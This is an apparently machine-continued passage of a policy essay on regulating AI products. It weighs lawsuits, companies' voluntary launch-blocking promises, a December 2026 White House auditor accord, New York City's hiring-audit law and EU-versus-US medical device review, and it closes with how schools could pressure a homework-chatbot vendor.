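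Lawsuits seem to change products. After several of them, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18, and OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued. But journalists and legislators were pressing both companies at the same time, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that rulings could set safety standards before federal law does.

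A lawsuit usually starts after someone has been hurt, and it does little about slow harms that many people share. Liability can also discourage a company from keeping honest records, because a lawyer may advise against writing down a hazard that the company doesn't intend to fix. A legal duty to assess risks helps by making it harder for the company to avoid knowing about them.

### Promises by companies

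Companies can also set their own rules for holding back a release. OpenAI has promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, and its leaders already receive advice from an internal safety group. A company can apply such a rule within days, using information that outsiders don't have. But the leaders who make the rule can waive it, and they are under the most pressure to do so when a competitor is about to launch.

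On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards are final. The accord is voluntary, and a company that hires an auditor doesn't necessarily need the auditor's approval to release a model.

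The homework chatbot company's most useful promise would be to give one named person the power to stop a launch, and to tell the schools whenever that person stops one or is overridden. That person shouldn't earn a bonus for launching on time.

### Paperwork or better products

Critics of mandatory assessments argue that companies will produce documents instead of safer products. New York City's experience supports them. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers had a lot of discretion to decide whether it covered their tools. A chatbot company that decides whether its own update is "material" has similar discretion.

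Government departments can meet the same legal duty to assess privacy with very different levels of care. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared how two US departments assessed privacy when they planned to use radio chips in travel documents. The Department of Homeland Security took the duty far more seriously than the State Department. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to Homeland Security's expert and relatively independent privacy staff, though two cases can't prove that explanation.

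The best evidence for strict review comes from medical devices. In a BMJ study, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new devices. Of the devices approved first in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that the EU-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 6.2.

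Both systems required many documents. In Europe, private organisations that makers chose and paid could certify a device if it was safe and performed as intended. In the United States, the FDA generally wanted stronger evidence that high-risk devices helped patients, and it could refuse approval. The study doesn't prove that stricter review caused the difference, because makers may have launched their riskier devices in Europe first. European patients also got some useful devices earlier. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an auditor paid by the maker can replace a regulator that can refuse approval.

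A regulator could reserve approval for the most dangerous products and changes, since it couldn't realistically approve every change to every chatbot. It could also inspect a random sample of assessments from other companies, including small ones. Even if an inspector visited only one company in twenty, the homework chatbot company would have a reason to do its assessment properly.

Schools can refuse to buy a homework chatbot until they have seen the test results, and can write into the contract that the company can't replace the model during term without their agreement. A single head teacher has little influence over a large developer, but fifty schools buying together could delay a small company's launch by a term.
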